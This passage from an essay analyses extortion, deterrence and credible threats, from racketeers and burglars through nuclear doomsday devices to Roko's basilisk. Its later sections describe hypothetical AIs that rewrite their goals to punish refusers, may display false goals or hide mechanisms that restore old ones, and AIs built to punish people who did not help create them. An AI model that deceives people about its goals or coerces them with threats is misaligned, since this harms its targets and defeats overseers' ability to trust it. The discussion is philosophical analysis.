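The racketeer's $5,000 loss represents the expense of an attack and the risk of arrest. He does best if the owner pays, while the owner prefers the default to paying. An attack leaves the racketeer worse off than backing down or staying at home, so he gains from threatening only if the threat works. The attack also leaves the owner worse off than the default, which distinguishes extortion from hard bargaining. A buyer who threatens to walk away unless the seller drops her price may also lose by carrying out his threat, but a seller who refuses is no worse off than she was before.

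*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from a trade. Once the racketeer has made his threat, any payment below $200,000 leaves both him and the owner better off than an attack would, just as any price within a certain range leaves both a buyer and a seller better off than no sale.

One reader replied to Armstrong that we should compare reputations rather than defaults, since it helps to be known for refusing extortion and for being willing to trade. A commenter on Nesov's post had made a similar point, saying he wanted the threatener to pick someone else and the trader to pick him. Another commenter explained that reputation has these effects because people invest in what they expect to be profitable. If you pay blackmailers, they will spend more on digging up your secrets or kidnapping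 your relatives, and if you buy from traders, they will spend more on stocking things you want.

This approach still involves imagining a different situation, but a more definite one than "the default". We keep the other party as they are, change only what they believe about how you will respond, and ask what they would have done. The two sides do not have to agree about what is normal or fair. Being willing to trade also doesn't mean accepting whatever terms are offered, since a customer can benefit from being known both for buying and for refusing to be overcharged.

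Nesov later suggested in the comments that "you are being blackmailed when you wish this wouldn't be happening", and that the right response is whatever makes the situation least likely to arise. Someone who refuses accepts a worse result after a threat so that there will be fewer threats. Armstrong objected that this also describes the blackmailer, who accepts a worse result by carrying out the attack so that fewer people will refuse. Nesov replied that the blackmailer, unlike the target, could have avoided the encounter by not making a threat.

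### The test as a formula

The test becomes more precise if we compare two policies over many years. Let dC be the chance that a known complier faces the situation in a given year, and dR the chance that a known refuser does. Let c be the cost of complying, f the chance of harm after a refusal, and L the size of the harm. The average yearly costs are then:

complying as a policy = dC × c

refusing as a policy = dR × f × L

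With a hazard, dC equals dR. The family by the river faces the same flood risk whether or not people think it would buy barriers, so dC and dR are both 1 and drop out. That leaves the earlier comparison between a $500 barrier and an expected loss of $2,000. Likewise, an AI disaster would be no less likely if developers knew that a particular donor would give nothing.

With a pure threat, dR is near zero. In the earlier example of the house on a hill, the demand for $500 a year carried the same stakes as the flood. Once a racketeer is at the owner's door, paying looks $1,500 cheaper to her than refusing. But suppose he approaches known payers every year and known refusers only one year in ten. A policy of paying then costs $500 a year, while a policy of refusing costs 0.1 × 0.01 × $200,000, or $200 a year, so refusing is better by $300. The results differ because the first calculation assumes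 he has already come, while the second includes how her policy affects the frequency of his visits.

The racketeer has reason to visit refusers less often than payers. He gets $500 from each payer he visits. A known refuser gives him nothing, and visiting one costs him $50 on average, because there is a 1% chance that he will have to mount a $5,000 attack. He might still visit a refuser one year in ten because he forgets who refuses or has not heard that the owner does. An owner's resolution never to pay can keep him away only if he knows about it.

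But refusing is not always the better policy against a threat. With these figures, refusing is cheaper only if the racketeer approaches refusers less than a quarter as often as payers, because $500 is a quarter of $2,000. If he approached refusers three years in ten, refusing would cost $600 a year, compared with $500 for paying. If he attacked after every refusal, refusing would be cheaper only if he approached refusers less than one four-hundredth as often as payers. A low dR shows that a reputation for refusing offers some protection, but the owner still has to check whether it offers enough.

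Other targets can raise both dR and f. Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets, one of whom resists. Attacking that one shows the other nineteen that the extorter is serious, so he may even want somebody to refuse. If each of the nineteen then pays $500, he collects $9,500, which more than covers the $5,000 cost of an attack. The attack is profitable even if he knew beforehand that the resister would never give in, whereas he would gain nothing by attacking a known refuser who was his only possible target. The incentives reverse when many possible threateners face a single target, as when a government refuses to negotiate with any hostage-taker. The government then has to consider everyone who might try next, while each hostage-taker has no other targets to impress.

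Extorters can also disguise their threats. A commenter on Nesov's post described one who claims to have discovered somebody else's plan to hurt you and offers to prevent it for a fee. Someone who refuses every demand they recognise as a threat may still pay him, so a reputation for refusing threats can lead extorters to pose as protectors.

### Insurers and racketeers

An insurer and a racketeer both collect regular payments from people who are afraid of fire. The insurer may describe in detail what a fire would do, but turning him away doesn't make a house more likely to burn. The racketeer has to burn some houses, or at least convince people that he could. Both may stop calling on someone who never buys. This leaves the risk of fire unchanged in the insurer's case, but removes most of the risk that the racketeer created. dR therefore has to measure exposure to the danger, not to the sales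 visit.

The word "blackmail" once covered both payment for a service and payment extorted by threats. In *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993), the political theorist Russell Hardin recounts that one early use referred to the tribute that English people living along the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. They paid "white rent" in silver and blackmail in kind, such as cattle or labour. Hardin points out that the chieftains were exchanging one service for another if they were selling protection against other marauders, but were practising extortion like the modern mafia if they were selling protection against their own raids.

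A border farmer could have applied the test by asking whether there would be fewer raids if the chieftain knew the farmer would never pay. Other marauders would have come regardless, so protection against them was worth buying at the right price. A chieftain who raided only to make people pay would have had less reason to raid a farmer who would never do so. But raiders also took cattle, and if a raid brought in more than it cost, the chieftain would have kept raiding farmers who refused to pay, and might have raided them first. Paying could then have been cheaper for the farmer, even though the chieftain was still a thief. The test helps a target decide how to respond, but it can give the same result for an honest protector and a robber who profits from his raids.

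### Burglars who respond to locks

Burglars, unlike rivers, choose between houses, so the danger of burglary depends on a household's policy even though burglars make no demands. A policy of never responding to the danger usually increases it, whereas the same policy tends to discourage extortion. A family known never to lock its doors, for example, attracts more burglars. *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* (Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) examined survey data for England and Wales from 1992 to 2011/12 and found strong indications that better household security helped cause the fall in burglary.

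The formula needs adjusting for locks, because the household pays for them whether or not a burglar comes, and some burglars get in anyway. Suppose locks cost $100 a year and a burglary costs $4,000. If burglars break into 1% of locked houses and 4% of houses known to be unlocked each year, a household with locks loses $100 + $40, or $140 a year on average, and a household without them loses $160, so the locks are worth buying. The householder has to use the risks that apply after burglars have reacted to whether the house is locked, which may differ from the average risk on the street.

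The evidence on burglar alarms is less clear. Tilley, Thompson and Farrell (2015), in *Do burglar alarms increase burglary risk?*, set out to confirm earlier evidence that alarms deter burglars. Using the same survey, the Crime Survey for England and Wales, they found instead that alarms had become associated with a higher risk of burglary with entry. They advise caution about this result, and the association alone does not show that alarms attract burglars. For example, people may buy alarms because they live in places with more burglary.

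But suppose that alarms did attract burglars, perhaps by suggesting that there was something worth stealing. A household known to do without one would then be safer, so dR would be lower than dC, as it is with a racketeer. Burglars would still not be threatening anyone into buying alarms, because they would gain nothing from the sale and would not have chosen burglary to bring it about. An alarm would be a precaution that made things worse, like an ungrounded lightning rod. The test identifies a threat only if ignoring the danger makes it smaller because somebody wants the target to comply and has less reason to create the danger if the target won't.

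### When the two sides disagree about the default

Armstrong's game gives a clear result only if everyone accepts the same default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed that Cuba would have no nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought that any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each side could see itself as defending the default against an extorter. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the outcome without a deal seemed to be nuclear war, and hardly any demand would count as extortion compared with that.

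Pay disputes raise the same problem. Suppose managers say they will close a plant unless the workers accept a 10% pay cut. The union treats the company's long record of decent pay as the default, while the managers reply that the industry is declining and falling pay is now normal. Under the known-refuser test, the workers can instead ask whether the managers would still close the plant if they knew the workers would never accept a cut. If the plant loses money at current wages, they probably would, so the closure is a hazard and the workers should decide whether their jobs are worth 10% of their pay. If the plant makes a good profit, the managers would probably drop the demand. The company's accounts are better evidence on this question than on what counts as normal pay.

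The test doesn't show who should give way when both sides are making threats. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that when firefighters strike, the city and the union accuse each other of endangering the public. The city would benefit from a reputation for never giving in to strikes, and the union from a reputation for never going back to work without a raise. If both acquire these reputations, nobody puts out the fires. Armstrong thinks that two superpowers in a cold war are in a similar position. Neither can walk away or ignore the other, and there is no clear default, so he concludes that there is no "best behaviour" for either.

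The answer can also depend on whether we consider one person's policy or a group's. Another commenter mentioned nineteenth-century railway companies that made third-class benches uncomfortable so that passengers would pay for second class. If no passenger would ever have paid for second class, the companies would have had no reason to do this. But a single passenger known to refuse would still have sat on the same hard bench, so buying a better seat was sensible for any one traveller. As a group, the passengers were paying to avoid a discomfort that the companies had created because passengers would pay to avoid it.

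### The photographer and the couple

Suppose a photographer taking pictures of a street accidentally photographs an adulterous couple, then offers to sell them the picture. This is blackmail in the ordinary legal sense, but whether a reputation for refusing to pay would protect the couple depends on what else the photographer can do with the picture. Hardin compares two versions of such a case. In both, the seller can legally publish the information, and the target would pay to keep it private.

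In one version, the press would print the picture but not pay for it. If the couple refuse to pay, the photographer gains nothing by releasing it, so she has little reason to approach a couple who she knows will refuse. They still aren't entirely safe, because releasing the picture takes her almost no effort and she might do it out of spite. In the other version, a newspaper would pay her, say, $1,000, while the couple would pay up to $3,000. If the couple refuse, she sells to the newspaper, and if she knows in advance that they will refuse, she does so without asking them. Both she and the couple would do better if the couple bought the picture for any price between $1,000 and $3,000 than if the newspaper published it.

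The couple would most like to pay nothing and have her keep the photograph to herself. Hardin argues that this outcome is not really available, since someone who can sell information will probably release it eventually. He regards the deal as an exchange like any other, but she might take the couple's money and sell the picture anyway. They could prevent this only with a contract that courts would enforce. Even then, a second photographer might turn up with another picture, and they would not get back what they had paid the first.

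We can also apply the test earlier, by asking why the photograph exists. If the photographer was taking a picture of something else, the couple's reputation for paying or refusing made no difference. If she waits outside hotels because couples pay, known refusers have less to fear from her, unless newspapers pay enough to keep her there. In a third case, no photographer means to catch anyone, but those who work far from the hotels cannot earn a living and change jobs, so only those near the hotels remain. Nobody chose the danger to make couples pay, so Nozick's third condition is not met, but couples' willingness to pay still helps to sustain the danger. One couple's refusal would not remove these photographers, but if couples in general refused, many of them could go out of business.

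Hardin draws a similar distinction when he considers what the law should be. A particular sale of a photograph may benefit both parties even though a general right to make such sales would do harm, for example by encouraging people to collect secrets. The law might also ban all such sales because courts would make too many mistakes identifying the harmless ones. Hardin does not claim to know whether a ban is better, because that depends on the actual effects of the rules.

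### Criminal law

Governments threaten people with prison partly to deter crime, and these threats are still threats when they are justified. When a commenter on Nesov's post proposed defining blackmail by the two parties' payoffs, another reader noted that punishing a criminal would then count as blackmail.

But the test gives a different result for someone deciding whether to break the law. If a man is known to ignore the law against burglary, police watch him more closely, and a court that convicts him will lock him up to protect other people and to deter anyone who might copy him. His reputation increases the danger, so he should treat prison as he would a hazard and obey the law. This is the same problem as with Armstrong's twenty targets, except that the audience is the public. A tax office may likewise spend more on prosecuting one evader than it recovers from him, because millions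 of other people are deciding whether to pay.

We can't solve the problem by considering everyone's policy together. If everybody ignored a law, the government would often give up enforcing it, because punishing everyone would be expensive and deter nobody. Burglars as a group might gain from being known to ignore the law, just as shopkeepers as a group gain from being known to ignore a protection racket. To treat the two cases differently, we need a reason to want the law's demand to succeed and the racket's to fail.

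Commenters on Nesov's post suggested that blackmail is a threat that social conventions do not approve, or an unprovoked one. Either definition exempts the punishment of burglars, but only by reintroducing a baseline of accepted or proper conduct. Another test would allow only penalties that a government would have reason to impose even if they deterred nobody. Confining a violent man could qualify because it protects the people he might attack, but a fine for parking on a busy road probably would not.

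Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) calls for an international ban on building superhuman AI and distinguishes such a law from individual acts of violence. He emphasises predictability. In a well-run state, he argues, force comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn, and they are supposed to know that they can pay their taxes and "then not get shot". This makes law easier to live with than banditry, where the next demand could come from anyone. But a racketeer can also be predictable if he publishes his prices and keeps his word. Yudkowsky accepts that predictable force can still be unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two-thirds of the harvest and gets little in return.

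Hardin's approach to blackmail is a better supplement to the test. He judges rules by whether they would benefit people in general if everyone considered them before any particular dispute. Nearly everybody gains if the threat of prison prevents burglary, including most burglars, who have homes and possessions of their own. People in general lose if threats of arson succeed, because more people then take up arson and others must spend money defending themselves. Hardin concludes that violence and threats of violence are unacceptable except to oppose violence, since allowing people to settle other matters with them could not benefit everyone.

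For law, then, we have to ask about the demand as well as the danger, and whether the people subject to that demand would be better off if all of them were known to comply. A tax that pays for levees can meet this condition even though each householder would rather the neighbours paid. Protection money fails the condition because the householders would need no protection if none of them paid. The peasant's rent probably fails too, but a single peasant may still have to pay it as long as the landlord punishes every refusal.

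## Credible threats and enforcers built to punish

The peasant pays because the landlord punishes every refusal. Many people who make threats would have no reason to carry them out after a refusal. Suppose a man tells a shop owner that he will ruin $5,000 of her stock unless she gives him $1,000. Ruining the stock would cost him $200, allowing for the risk of arrest, and he would gain nothing from it.

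The owner can predict what he will do by starting from his last decision. Once she has refused, he can ruin the stock and be $200 worse off, or go home and lose nothing. If he cares only about money, he will go home, so she can safely refuse. He can follow the same reasoning, so he has no reason to threaten her. A bigger threat, such as a fire, would not help him, because he would still gain nothing by carrying it out after she had refused.

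A threat is credible if its target has good reason to expect that the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. The target doesn't have to be certain. The shop owner does better to pay $1,000 if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that she will lose her $5,000 stock by refusing, and if she believes that the man will leave her alone once she has paid. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that promises fail for the same reason as threats. They imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad, human-like abilities, that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AGI would only lose by rewarding her, so she has no reason to expect the reward.

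Roko's critics raised the same problem in 2010. By the time the AI he imagined could punish anyone, punishment would not change whether people's donations had helped to create it.

### Reputation and commitment

The man has a reason to punish refusals if he has other shops to visit. Ruining one owner's stock costs him $200, but if this persuades just one other owner to pay, he is $800 ahead. Armstrong's extorter, who has twenty targets, has the same reason to punish.

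This remedy stops working towards the end of a career. When the man reaches the last shop he will ever visit, he has nobody left to convince that his threats are real, so its owner can refuse to pay. The owner of the second-to-last shop can see that punishing her would not make the last owner pay, so she can refuse too, and in strict logic the same reasoning applies to every earlier shop. In practice owners seldom follow it that far, because nobody knows which shop will be the last and some suspect that the man enjoys punishing people. But an AI that already ran the world, as Roko's does, might have few people left to convince.

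The other standard remedy is commitment, which means removing or penalising one's own later option to back down. Suppose the man gives a friend $300, which the friend keeps if the owner refuses to pay and the man doesn't ruin her stock. After a refusal, backing down would cost him $300 and ruining the stock only $200, so he will ruin the stock. If she pays, he gets the full $300 back.

The arrangement fails if the two friends can renegotiate. Once the shop owner refuses, the man would lose $200 by ruining the stock, and his friend would gain nothing. Both would be better off if the friend kept $100, returned $200 and let the man go home. An owner who foresees this will not be convinced by the deposit. Commitments therefore work best when nobody involved can undo them.

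The economist Thomas Schelling made commitments of this kind central to the study of conflict. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, credits him and other strategists with noticing that being irrational, having fewer options or lacking relevant information may help someone deter an opponent. A man known for uncontrollable rages doesn't need a deposit, and a man who has gone where no message can reach him can't call off an accomplice. In Kavka's own example, a small country disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal, may deter a larger one.

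### The paradox of deterrence

Some threateners can't stake a deposit or exploit their own rages, so they have only their intention to punish. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka asked whether a rational and decent person could form such an intention. His main example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. But if the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

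Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. People normally intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results. A nation trying to deter a rival wants to have the intention to retaliate because of its effect on the rival, and may have no desire to retaliate. If the rival is deterred, the nation never has to act on the intention.

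A rational person's intentions depend on what they think they have reason to do, so someone who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating cannot form the intention to retaliate through willpower alone. A vengeful person could form it easily. Kavka therefore argued that a good person might have a duty to try to become worse, perhaps through re-education that would leave them willing to retaliate. He answered the objection that bluffing would be easier by saying that a person could bluff while trying to change.

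Kavka later isolated the difficulty in his "toxin puzzle". A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. The winner receives the money in the morning and does not have to drink the toxin. But people who know they will have no reason to drink it when the afternoon comes will find it hard to intend to do so at midnight.

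In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) distinguished Kavka's paradox, which is about morality, from a similar one about rationality, in which forming an intention would serve a person's goals but carrying it out would not. The man in the shop faces this second paradox. If he cannot bluff, a real intention to ruin the stock might earn him $1,000, but acting on it would cost him $200.

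### Gauthier and Lewis

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) explains the reasoning with a story about two farmers. Suppose my crops will be ready next week and yours a week later. We would each do better if we harvested together, but you will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, I will gain nothing by helping you, even in reputation. You know this and can tell when I am lying, so we each harvest alone.

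Gauthier thought that a theory of rationality that led to this result must be mistaken. On his account, I should compare whole courses of action. The best one open to me is to sincerely assure you that I will help, and then help. Taking your help and leaving for Florida would be better for me, but I cannot choose that course in advance, because a sincere assurance includes the intention to keep it. So I have good reason to help when the time comes.

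Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sided with Gauthier, arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Lewis agreed with Kavka. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so the first can be right and the second wrong. He wrote that, sadly, the right action might cause the wrong one.

Lewis considered a reply that Gauthier could make. To give yourself an intention, you have to give yourself something that will move you to act on it. That would be a desire, and acting on a desire you have is rational. Lewis answered that if the new desire conflicts with the rest of what you want, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense.

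Threats also differ from the farmers' assurances in how a person fares after keeping their word. A farmer who returns his neighbour's help is still better off than if he had harvested alone, whereas a man who ruins the stock after a refusal loses $200 and would have done better not to make the threat. According to the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory covered both assurances and threats, but his 1994 theory covered only assurances. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, tries to bring threats back under the theory.

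The shop owner can leave this dispute unsettled. She needs to know what the man will do, and a philosophical argument that he ought to ruin her stock is poor evidence that he will. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour made a related criticism of Gauthier, writing that his calculations about deterrence make sense only if earlier commitments ensure that the threatener will carry out the threat.

Lewis also doubted that real nuclear deterrence was paradoxical. After a large attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining missiles and stop the war. Since retaliation might do some good, a president could sincerely intend to decide at the time whether it was right. Lewis thought the possibility of retaliation would deter an enemy very well. A large enough harm can deter even when it is unlikely. The shop owner needs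 to see a 20% chance of attack before she will pay, but a government would give up a great deal to avoid a 1% chance of nuclear war.

### Machines that leave no later choice

A threatener who might back down can also hand the decision to punish to an enforcer. Kavka wrote that strategists had considered two kinds of "retaliation-agents": people with a strong desire to punish the offence and machines that punish it automatically. He added a third, the threatener's own future self, altered to be willing to punish.

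The simplest enforcer is a machine. Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, defines an "automated retaliation-device" as one that its owner can program to retaliate against an offence and that nobody can switch off for a set period. He compares it to the "doomsday devices" of 1950s fiction. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) has the best-known example, a Soviet machine that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country. Such a machine removes the last decision, from which the shop owner reasoned backwards. But the one in the film doesn't deter anyone, because the Soviet leaders have not yet announced it.

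Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet planners expected to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory, so they worried that an attack might first kill everyone able to give the order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which used special command missiles that could send launch orders directly to individual silos. People often call it "Dead Hand" and describe it as a doomsday machine, but Podvig's account is more cautious.

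Before the system could launch, the country's leaders had to issue a preliminary command, which they could do in response to an alarm. This authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed that nuclear explosions had occurred and that the leadership and the main military command post were gone. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. Soviet documents suggest that in the 1980s planners discussed having the post launch automatically during a crisis and telling the adversary that they had switched this mode on. The idea did not get enough support from the leadership, and according to the same documents the system never operated that way.

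Former Soviet officials gave different accounts in interviews by a Pentagon contractor, which Burr and Savranskaya (2009) summarise in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger, with sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation and atmospheric changes, but had stopped developing it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the military had deployed the trigger for use only in crises. Their account contradicts Danilevich's, but it is compatible with Podvig's if the equipment existed and nobody ever turned it on.

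Perimeter was a poor threat, because hardly anyone knew about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) quotes the chief Soviet arms negotiator of the time, who said that nobody had told him about it. The system may have had a different purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces part of a *Wired* article in which two sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, say that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. If they could count on retaliation even after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful alarm, whether or not the enemy knew that the system existed.

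Such a device can also go wrong. RAND, an American research organisation, lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack among the ways that Russia and the United States could stumble into nuclear war. RAND describes the system as automated, which is a stronger claim than Podvig's evidence supports. An enforcer that sometimes punishes by mistake endangers people who have complied. It also weakens its owner's demand, because complying then protects them less.

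Even a believable threat may not produce compliance. In summer 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president of Russia, alluded to Dead Hand during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025) reports that Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines into position.

### Credible and permissible punishments

Philosophers of punishment have used imaginary devices to ask whether it is permissible to carry out a threat. This is a separate question from whether anyone should believe the threat. Larry Alexander's "The Doomsday Machine" (1980) and Warren Quinn's "The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish" (1985) argue in similar steps, which Finkelstein sets out:

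1. People may threaten others with harm to stop them from doing wrong.
2. If they may make the threat, they may program a machine to carry it out.
3. If the machine may inflict the harm, they may inflict it themselves when the threat fails.

Alexander requires only that the act is wrong and that the potential wrongdoer was notified of the penalty. He accepts that a town could therefore set up a machine gun to fire on trespassers on the courthouse lawn, as long as it advertised the gun well enough. Quinn bases the right to threaten on the right of self-defence, and Farrell reports that Quinn, unlike Alexander, would not allow the same deadly penalty for every offence.

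Farrell explains why someone might accept the second step. Installing a device makes innocent people safer without harming anyone. It raises the chance of harm only for people who go on to do wrong, which they had no right to do.

The third step is weaker because a person who installs a device decides before anyone has done wrong, when the device may still prevent the offence, while a person who punishes by hand must decide again after it is too late to prevent it. Finkelstein objects that arguing from the device avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is how to justify a separate act of violence that has no other purpose. Farrell agrees that the argument moves too quickly from devices to ordinary threats.

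Whether a punishment is credible is a separate question from whether it is permissible. The threat of the machine gun on the lawn would be credible, but few people would think it justified. A town may have the right to fine people for littering, but if it employs no inspectors, nobody has reason to fear the fine.

Alexander's and Quinn's arguments don't justify the man in the shop, since the owner does nothing wrong by keeping her $1,000. Roko's AI comes closer in one respect, because it would spare people who had never heard of existential risk, which resembles Alexander's requirement of notice. But most moral views don't treat keeping part of one's income as a wrong that deserves punishment. If someone did, Alexander's argument might show that the AI would be allowed to punish the donor, but it would give no evidence that the AI would do so.

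### When a device pays for itself

A device can make a threat believable and still be a bad investment. Suppose the man can buy a device for $100 that will ruin the owner's stock if she refuses, and that he cannot stop it. Each punishment still costs him $200. If she pays with probability *p*, he expects to receive 1,000*p* and to lose 200(1 − *p*) on punishment. Building the device pays only if

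1,000*p* − 200(1 − *p*) > 100

which means that *p* must be more than 25%. If she is as likely to pay as not, he makes $300 on average. If there is only a 10% chance that she will pay, he loses $180. Against an owner who he knows will refuse, he is certain to lose $300, though she may lose her stock as well if he misjudges her.

He also has to make sure she hears about the device before she decides. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the message reaches her in time, and a 50% chance that she pays if it does. Then *p* is only 20%, and he loses $60 on average.

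The threshold depends on what the device and the punishment cost. If one device could cover twenty shops, it would cost $5 a shop, and the man would need only about a 17% chance of each owner paying. If punishing cost nothing, a device for one shop would be profitable at any chance above 10%. A threatener who can punish cheaply therefore has a reason to gamble on people who will probably refuse, but still has no reason to buy a $100 device for someone who is certain to refuse.

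Once the man has switched the device on, the owner is in much the same position as someone facing a flood. The device will ruin her stock if she doesn't pay, whatever her reputation, and pleading with the man won't help. She can compare the $5,000 loss with the $1,000 price, or try to disable the device. The man can even say truthfully that the damage is now beyond his control, which sounds like the kind of prediction the Supreme Court allows employers to make.

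Building the device was still a threat. He chose the harm because it would give her a reason to pay, and he would not have spent $100 if he had known she would refuse. If she pays, he and others learn that devices work on her. Decision theorists disagree about whether a target should pay even when the blackmailer has started a device that nobody can stop. But a target who considers only the running device ignores how her policy affects how many devices people build.

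### Threateners who alter their own goals

A person who wants to become vengeful has to rely on something like Kavka's programme of re-education, but a machine might be able to rewrite its goals directly. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested that an AI might add a desire for revenge to its goals and then show an opponent what it had done. Miller and colleagues develop the idea, arguing that an AGI would usually make such a change only if it expected the change to serve its old goals, it cared how others would treat it, and others could at least partly observe its goals.

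Suppose an AI that cares only about money has demanded $1,000 and would have to spend $200 to punish a refusal. It gives itself a new desire to punish people who refuse, and satisfying that desire is worth $300 to it. Punishing a refusal now leaves it $100 better off by its new goals, so it will punish. If adding the desire costs $100, doing so is worthwhile by the AI's original goals when the target is more than 25% likely to pay, which is the same condition as for the shop device.

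The rewritten AI is like the running device. It will punish a refusal because it wants to, and the target cannot stop it by pointing out that punishment is useless. But the AI acquired this desire to make people comply, so the decision to rewrite itself was a threat. Lewis's reply to Gauthier also applies here. Punishing is now rational for the AI in the minimal sense that it satisfies a desire, although that desire may conflict with everything else the AI wants.

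Targets would have good reason to doubt an AI that claimed to have changed its goals. It might be displaying false goals, or it might have hidden a mechanism that would later restore the old ones. Miller and colleagues tell a story in which an AGI searches its own code for such a mechanism because it cannot be sure what its earlier self did. They also point out that reputation is less useful when an AI can rewrite its goals. If it can win back trust by altering itself again, it loses less by breaking its word, and others have less reason to rely on it.

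The same power can help a target. In the same story, the AGI makes itself hate giving in to blackmail and makes sure potential blackmailers know it, so for them *p* is close to zero.

Miller and colleagues expect an AGI that is by far the most powerful agent not to change its goals, because it would not need to worry about how others treated it. The motive for self-modification is strongest while an AI is still weak enough to need cooperation. This is a difficulty for Roko's scenario, because his donors had to decide before the AI existed, when there were no goals to inspect, and the AI could rewrite itself only after it had lost most of its reason to. The scenario works only if the donors' predictions could replace inspection.

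### A basilisk built on purpose

The scenario becomes more ordinary if living people set out to build the punisher. Suppose a group announces that it will create a powerful AI and program it to punish everyone who heard the announcement and did not help. The threat now comes from the builders, and the AI only enforces it. The builders already exist, can send messages and can see who has helped. People still have to judge whether the group will succeed, but they don't have to predict what a future mind would choose.

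That depends on how many of them help. Suppose 1,000 people hear the announcement. Helping costs each of them $1,000, the group needs 600 helpers to build the AI, and the punishment would be as bad as losing $10,000. Suppose also that nobody wants the AI for its own sake.

You should keep your money if you expect nobody else to help, because the AI will never exist, but you should pay if you expect everyone else to help, because the AI will exist whatever you do and $1,000 is less than $10,000. These are the only two stable outcomes, meaning that nobody would gain by being the only one to change their mind. With 1 to 599 helpers, the project fails and each helper has wasted $1,000. With exactly 600, any helper could stop the project by withdrawing, and would save $1,000 without being punished. With 600 to 999, everyone who has held out would do better to join.

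| Number who help | Does the group build the AI? | Who would do better by changing their mind? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Nobody |
| 1 to 599 | No | Each helper |
| 600 | Yes | Everyone |
| 601 to 999 | Yes | Each person who did not help |
| 1,000 | Yes | Nobody |

Economists call this a coordination problem because each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. A bank run works the same way. Depositors who trust one another leave their money where it is, but if they expect the others to withdraw, they have reason to withdraw first. Here everyone would prefer that nobody helped, since that costs them nothing. If they all help, they spend a total of $1 million to protect themselves from a machine that would not exist without their money.

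People are usually unsure what the others will do. Someone who thinks the group has a 5% chance of success expects to lose $500 by holding out, which is less than the price of helping. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is $2,000 and helping is cheaper. With these figures, the threat works only on people who put the chance above 10%. The builders therefore have a reason to exaggerate their support, and public scepticism weakens the threat. Even the few LessWrong readers who thought Roko's argument was correct had little reason to expect hundreds of others to act on it.

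If 400 people wanted the AI for other reasons and would help without any threat, the group would need only 200 of the remaining 600. Those 600 might reasonably take the threat more seriously. A group that promised a cure for cancer as well as punishment would be more dangerous than one that only threatened punishment, because the promise could attract willing helpers.

The builders also face the same problem as the man in the shop. By the time the AI is ready, the donations have arrived. Programming it to punish people would take more work and might cause terrible accidents, and it would not raise any more money. The builders would do better to leave the punishment out, and donors who foresee this have no reason to pay. A device solves the credibility problem only when it is running. Until then, a promise to build one is an ordinary threat, and the people making it can still back down, as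 the Soviet leaders did when they declined to put Perimeter into automatic mode.

Builders could try to close this gap by recruiting people who want to punish. Someone who has paid $1,000 out of fear may resent those who paid nothing, and might insist that the plan keep the punishment. The group could also set up a smaller enforcer right away. The group would then be running a protection racket, and its targets could judge the threat by whether it had hurt anyone yet.

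Rival builders weaken the threat further. Suppose several groups each promise to punish everyone who did not help that particular group, and only one of them can succeed. At most nine groups can each have more than a 10% chance. If there are twenty with equal chances, each has no more than 5%, so it isn't worth paying any of them. Rivals could also punish people for helping their competitors. If two groups are equally likely to succeed and threaten equal punishments, paying one reduces the danger from that group but increases the danger from the other by the same amount, so the donor loses $1,000 without reducing the overall risk.

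The police can also arrest living builders, and their own staff can expose them. They are therefore easier to deter than an AI that nobody can yet identify, and the 1,000 people have better uses for their money than paying up. Some builders might carry on however few people helped, out of spite or religious conviction, just as an AI might punish people for reasons of its own. A reputation for refusing to pay would not deter these builders. Their targets would have to treat the project much like a hazard, asking how likely it was to succeed and what it would take to stop it.

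## Paying or refusing once a threat has been made

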